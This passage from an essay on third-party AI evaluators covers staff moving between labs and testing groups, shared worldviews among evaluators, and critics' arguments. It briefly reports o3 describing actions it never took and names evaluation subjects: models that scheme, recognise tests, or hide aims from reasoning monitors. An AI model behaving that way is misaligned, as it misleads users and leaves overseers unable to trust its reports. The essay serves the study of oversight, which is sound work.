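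Working inside a lab speeds this up. Apollo's six people will spend four months in OpenAI's offices, long enough for some of them to make friends there and for OpenAI to notice who is good. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. This could keep out biased evaluators, but it also lets OpenAI learn about each evaluator before the work starts, and perhaps prefer the more agreeable ones.

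People also move from outsider-founded evaluators to labs. Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had come from such organisations. When they led a widely signed 2025 paper on reading models' reasoning for signs of trouble, Balesni worked at Apollo and Korbak at the UK institute. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before that, so he moved from a lab to an evaluator and then to another lab. Five weeks after OpenAI announced the dismissals, Balesni's former colleagues at Apollo announced that they would be moving into OpenAI's offices to examine its models.

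## What practitioners and critics say about shared worldviews

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak worked on the safety of advanced AI at both evaluators and labs. Moving between the two is probably easy because people on both sides agree on a great deal, including that humans could lose control of AI and that careful testing would help prevent it. Some critics think this agreement biases evaluators more than money or friendship does. The agreement is also harder to document than a grant, which leaves a record, because the evidence about beliefs comes from interviews, surveys and essays by people with strong beliefs of their own.

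### What the interviews and surveys found

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, raised the concern in September 2026 in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. In it, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between lab employees and many current evaluators. The two groups often share professional and social networks and belong to "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks. Bogen and her colleagues warn that this could produce a "monoculture" and weaken scrutiny. Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and two colleagues quote these remarks and build on them in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

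Bogen, one of the people warning about entanglement, has herself worked both outside and inside a large AI company. She co-wrote research showing how Facebook's ad delivery could lead to biased outcomes, and later led responsible AI strategy at Meta, Facebook's owner, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Her career also shows that a large AI company contains more than one worldview. Someone who measured bias at Meta will probably worry about different things from someone who worked on alignment at OpenAI, as Barnes and Christiano did.

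Kalkar and colleagues also write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with lab staff, citing *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025). That paper is based on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. Most of them audit algorithms, write technical standards or certify auditors. Only two are listed as model evaluators, and two others are anonymous. None is listed as a lab employee or as a person harmed by an AI system. *Going pro?* thanks participants including Chris Painter of METR and an auditor from ORCAA, the firm that examined HireVue's hiring software. The interviews are about AI auditing in general, and 15 people are too few to show how similarly the few dozen who test frontier models think.

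The people Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that auditing takes technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each it takes and who should certify auditors. They did not sound like a monoculture. If one exists, it is probably confined to the smaller group that works with frontier labs. Groves and colleagues also found that a sense of moral purpose motivates many practitioners, but warned that it may erode when clients want quick or convenient results. METR's staff face less of that pressure than most because no lab pays for their assessments.

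Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) conducted a survey at Virginia State University for a state commission considering whether Virginia should use independent bodies to verify AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. This partly supports the case for former insiders, but a state may want to know whether an agency's software treats benefit claimants properly, and years of training large models would teach an evaluator little about that. The Virginia report also describes an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". METR came close to that in 2025, when it accepted OpenAI's assurances without verifying them.

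These studies are less independent of one another than they look. Bogen co-wrote both the CDT article and *Going pro?*, and Gabriella Waters, one of Kalkar's co-authors, works at the university that produced the Virginia survey. People who write about entanglement among evaluators are evidently closely connected themselves, so their agreement should count for less than the same conclusion from three unconnected teams.

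The research also leaves out much of the world. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that Anka Reuel and colleagues, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), found that people from poorer countries are consistently underrepresented, both as evaluators and in what evaluations cover. Yet seven of the ten people Reuel's team interviewed were in the United States, and the others were in Canada, France and Britain.

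### Why a monoculture weakens second opinions

Hiring several evaluators is the obvious remedy for one evaluator's blind spots. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks labs to bring in multiple organisations with "differing viewpoints" and to let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff. How much this helps depends on how different the evaluators really are.

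Suppose each evaluator has a 60 per cent chance of finding a serious problem (a *d* of 0.6 in the earlier notation). If their chances are independent, two evaluators will both miss the problem 16 per cent of the time, and five will all miss it 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose they all come from the same circle, and 30 per cent of serious problems are of a kind that nobody in the circle looks for. Each evaluator can still find 60 per cent overall by catching six in seven of the rest. But two evaluators will now both miss a problem 31 per cent of the time, and five will all miss it 30 per cent of the time.

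Five favourable reports from evaluators who share a worldview would reassure the public far more than they should. This could happen even if none of the evaluators were timid or dishonest, and stricter rules on shares or job offers would not prevent it. Publishing disagreements, as the Forum proposes, would at least give readers some sign of how much the evaluators differ.

### The criticism that evaluators neglect everyday harms

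Kalkar and colleagues think the focus on catastrophic risk serves the labs. In their account, labs hold the information that evaluators need, so they largely decide what gets tested, who tests it and what the public hears. Evaluators become good at answering developers' questions, lawmakers copy these priorities into legislation, and harms that are already common receive little attention. In such a system, a formally independent evaluator can still work mostly under terms the labs set.

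Their example of where this leads is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. It would have let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most of the harm AI does today is far below that threshold. Michigan's unemployment agency, for instance, relied on an outside company for data about its automated system and could not give state auditors credible and complete records, which delayed their audits. An evaluator that tests frontier models for signs of scheming would never come across a problem like this.

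A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote similarly warns that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, Broadband Breakfast reports. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, compares AI with medicine in the institute's *ex googlers are planning ai human hybrid to prevent rogue models*. Regulators judge a drug's safety for a particular illness, dose and kind of patient, and West wants AI evaluations to be as specific about how people use a model.

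Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity a crank claim. He links many of the Forum's members to funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI catastrophes. If he is right about the danger, evaluators and labs share a mistaken view of it. Kalkar and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on his being right, since everyday harms could deserve more attention even if the catastrophic risks are real.

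The critics' claim about neglect is stronger than their claim about where the priorities came from. People outside the labs also fear AI catastrophe. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Respondents to the Virginia survey also thought independent verification most useful where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse". Only three of the eight American laws and proposals that Kalkar and colleagues compare concentrate on catastrophic risk. But those three are the ones that would require frontier developers to undergo regular outside audits, so the critics are right about the rules likely to affect the labs most.

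Kalkar and all three co-authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their kind of work would grow if lawmakers took their advice, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. An organisation of METR's size has to specialise and shouldn't be blamed for not covering every danger. The neglect of other dangers becomes serious when governments and labs treat specialists in one danger as if they covered AI safety as a whole.

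The remedies Kalkar and colleagues propose would also limit the influence of an evaluator's beliefs. Lawmakers rather than evaluators would decide which risks call for regulation. Evaluators would write down their questions and methods before testing, explain any later change, and separate planned tests from exploratory ones in their reports. They could keep their opinions about AI as long as these did not determine the findings. Forensic scientists also had to adopt safeguards, because expertise and good intentions did not protect them from bias.

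### The criticism that evaluations help the labs carry on

Gabriel Alfour attacks evaluators from the opposite direction. He advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, and he argues in an online essay that evaluation has become a favourite project of people who share his fear, yet has mainly helped the companies. He makes three main arguments:

- Tests prevent harm only if someone has to act on a bad result. Alfour knew of no model that outside evaluators had caused a company to block or delay.
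- Leading experts have warned of extinction but disagree about how likely it is and how to prevent it. Companies should therefore have to prove that their research is safe before continuing. Evaluators reverse this by letting companies continue until someone proves that a particular model is dangerous.
- Evaluators and lab staff share a culture, friends and career prospects. They therefore have the same biases, worry about the same failures and run the same tests.

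Alfour relies on evaluators' documents, his experience as a campaigner and conversations with unnamed insiders. The insiders told him that they couldn't criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to their models, but outsiders can't check those conversations. He also searched three evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found it twice on METR's, once on Apollo's and never on the UK institute's. This is weak evidence that they avoid the subject, because METR often writes about loss of control and catastrophe. But milder words may leave readers less alarmed than the evaluators are.

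Some people who replied to Alfour online thought he had the politics backwards. They argued that evaluators who develop tests make later regulation easier, because a legislature can't easily require a safety test that nobody knows how to run. One reader pointed out that several places, including the European Union and California, had already passed AI laws. Illinois has since added its audit requirement, which takes effect in 2028. This weakens Alfour's claim that evaluators depend on rules that don't exist, although requiring an audit is different from stopping a release. Broadband Breakfast quotes Bogen, who is no ally of Alfour's on extinction, making the related point that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

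METR's published reviews partly answer the argument about the burden of proof. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR asked whether the company had made an adequate case that the risk was low, which puts the burden on the company. But when METR found Anthropic's case about automated research inadequate, it still accepted the conclusion based on other evidence. Someone with Alfour's beliefs would probably have treated the failed argument as a reason to stop until the company produced a better one. Evaluators with different worldviews can therefore act differently on the same facts, and a lab would find METR's approach easier to accept.

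Alfour and his readers also argued about whether personal connections matter. One reader said that housemates can disagree, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do instead of whom they have lived with. Alfour answered that people who choose to live and work together are more likely to think alike, even if some don't. He is right that these connections are evidence, but we learn more about evaluators from their published reports than from where they used to live. Another reader thought the whole field was one social cluster whose members easily forget that anyone else exists, and wished that a competent team with no connection to it would start evaluating models.

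Kalkar and Alfour agree that labs have too much control over evaluators, but they want incompatible changes. An evaluator that followed Kalkar would spend more time on ordinary uses of AI and less on extinction, while one that followed Alfour would probably give up testing and campaign for a ban on superintelligence. Criticism from opposite sides doesn't prove that METR's own position is correct.

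### Whether agreement makes an evaluator lenient

METR defends its hiring on practical grounds. It has told potential donors that labs' safety arguments are becoming more complex and more dependent on the details of how the labs train their models. To judge these arguments, METR needs people who follow the latest safety research closely, including some who might otherwise work at the labs. This is a good reason to recruit them, but it also selects for certain beliefs. Someone who would consider joining a lab's safety team probably thinks that loss of control is a leading danger and that working alongside the companies is acceptable. People who think the labs should close are less likely to apply.

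METR says openly that it looks for catastrophic risks, so readers can treat its reports as a specialist's opinion on one kind of danger.

Sharing a lab's fear may make an evaluator stricter about that danger. An evaluator should warn when the expected harm of staying silent is greater than the expected harm of a false alarm. This is the case when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *p* is the chance that the problem is real, *M* is the harm of missing it and *F* is the harm of a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss would be four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore warn when *p* exceeds 20 per cent, and someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad should warn when *p* exceeds 1 per cent. People who fear that AI could escape human control take the second view, so they should be quicker to warn about it than an accountant with no opinion on the subject.

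METR's conduct partly fits this. It kept objecting that Anthropic's safety tests might miss a model that recognised them as tests, and few people would press that objection unless they took scheming seriously.

By the same formula, an evaluator who thinks biased hiring is a minor problem will assign it a low *M* and want much stronger evidence before warning about it. Beliefs also affect the estimate of *p*. For example, labs and evaluators both look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. If dangerous models' aims did not appear there, people who had learned to look there could all underestimate *p*, however much they feared the outcome.

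### What evaluators choose to test

We can test the claim about shared worldviews by looking at what evaluators study. Three explanations for their choices lead to different predictions:

- If founders carry a worldview out of the labs, insider-founded evaluators should concentrate on catastrophic risks more than outsider-founded ones do.
- If the wider AI safety community holds the worldview, both kinds of evaluator should concentrate on those risks, and people from other fields should study other harms.
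- If evaluators study these risks only to please the labs, they should choose different subjects when they don't need a lab's cooperation.

| Organisation | Founder from a frontier lab? | Main subject of its tests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes | Loss of control, automated AI research and weaknesses in monitoring |
| Transluce | Yes, briefly | Deception, manipulation and other unwanted behaviour |
| Goodfire | Yes | What happens inside models |
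| Apollo | No | Scheming against the people in charge |
| Redwood | No | Keeping control of models that work against their operators |
| SecureBio | No | Help with biological weapons |
| UK institute | No | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards |

The table is evidence against the first explanation. All four outsider-founded organisations concentrate on severe dangers, while two of the three insider-founded ones have a broader focus. Apollo Research says some of the most severe loss-of-control risks arise inside labs, before a model's release, and cites METR's Frontier Risk Report to argue that a company's procedures matter as much as its models. Similarly, Harmony Intelligence, another evaluator, reports in *Third-Party Evals* that its projects for two leading labs, a government and a research funder typically measured a specific catastrophic risk, with a strong focus on hacking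 and on what models can do on their own.

The pattern fits a worldview that a community shares, whether or not its members have worked at a lab. Ideas also pass between these organisations in conversation. The essay *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* opens by thanking Cotra and Christiano for discussions of the subject. In the comments, someone from Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers "would be a bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's existence. Redwood studies loss of control anyway, so fear of losing access can't be its main reason for doing so.

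METR did not need an invitation to test DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are openly available, yet it still lists the results among its assessments of loss-of-control risk. This also suggests that METR chooses this subject because its staff believe it matters.

Labs may still influence the field by choosing which evaluators to invite. The table includes mostly organisations that frontier labs have given access, and labs may seldom invite people who study hiring or disability. Kalkar's co-author Waters, for example, has proposed that disabled people help test AI tools in homes and workplaces. If labs keep inviting only evaluators who already share their safety teams' priorities, the field will follow the labs' agenda even though each evaluator sincerely chose its own priorities.

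A shared worldview doesn't stop people from noticing ordinary faults. A former OpenAI employee at Transluce helped show that o3's outputs described actions it had never taken, which could mislead people who use it for everyday work. But none of the seven organisations mainly tests how AI treats job applicants, benefit claimants or disabled users. Replacing METR's founder with a professor who shared her priorities would not change that.
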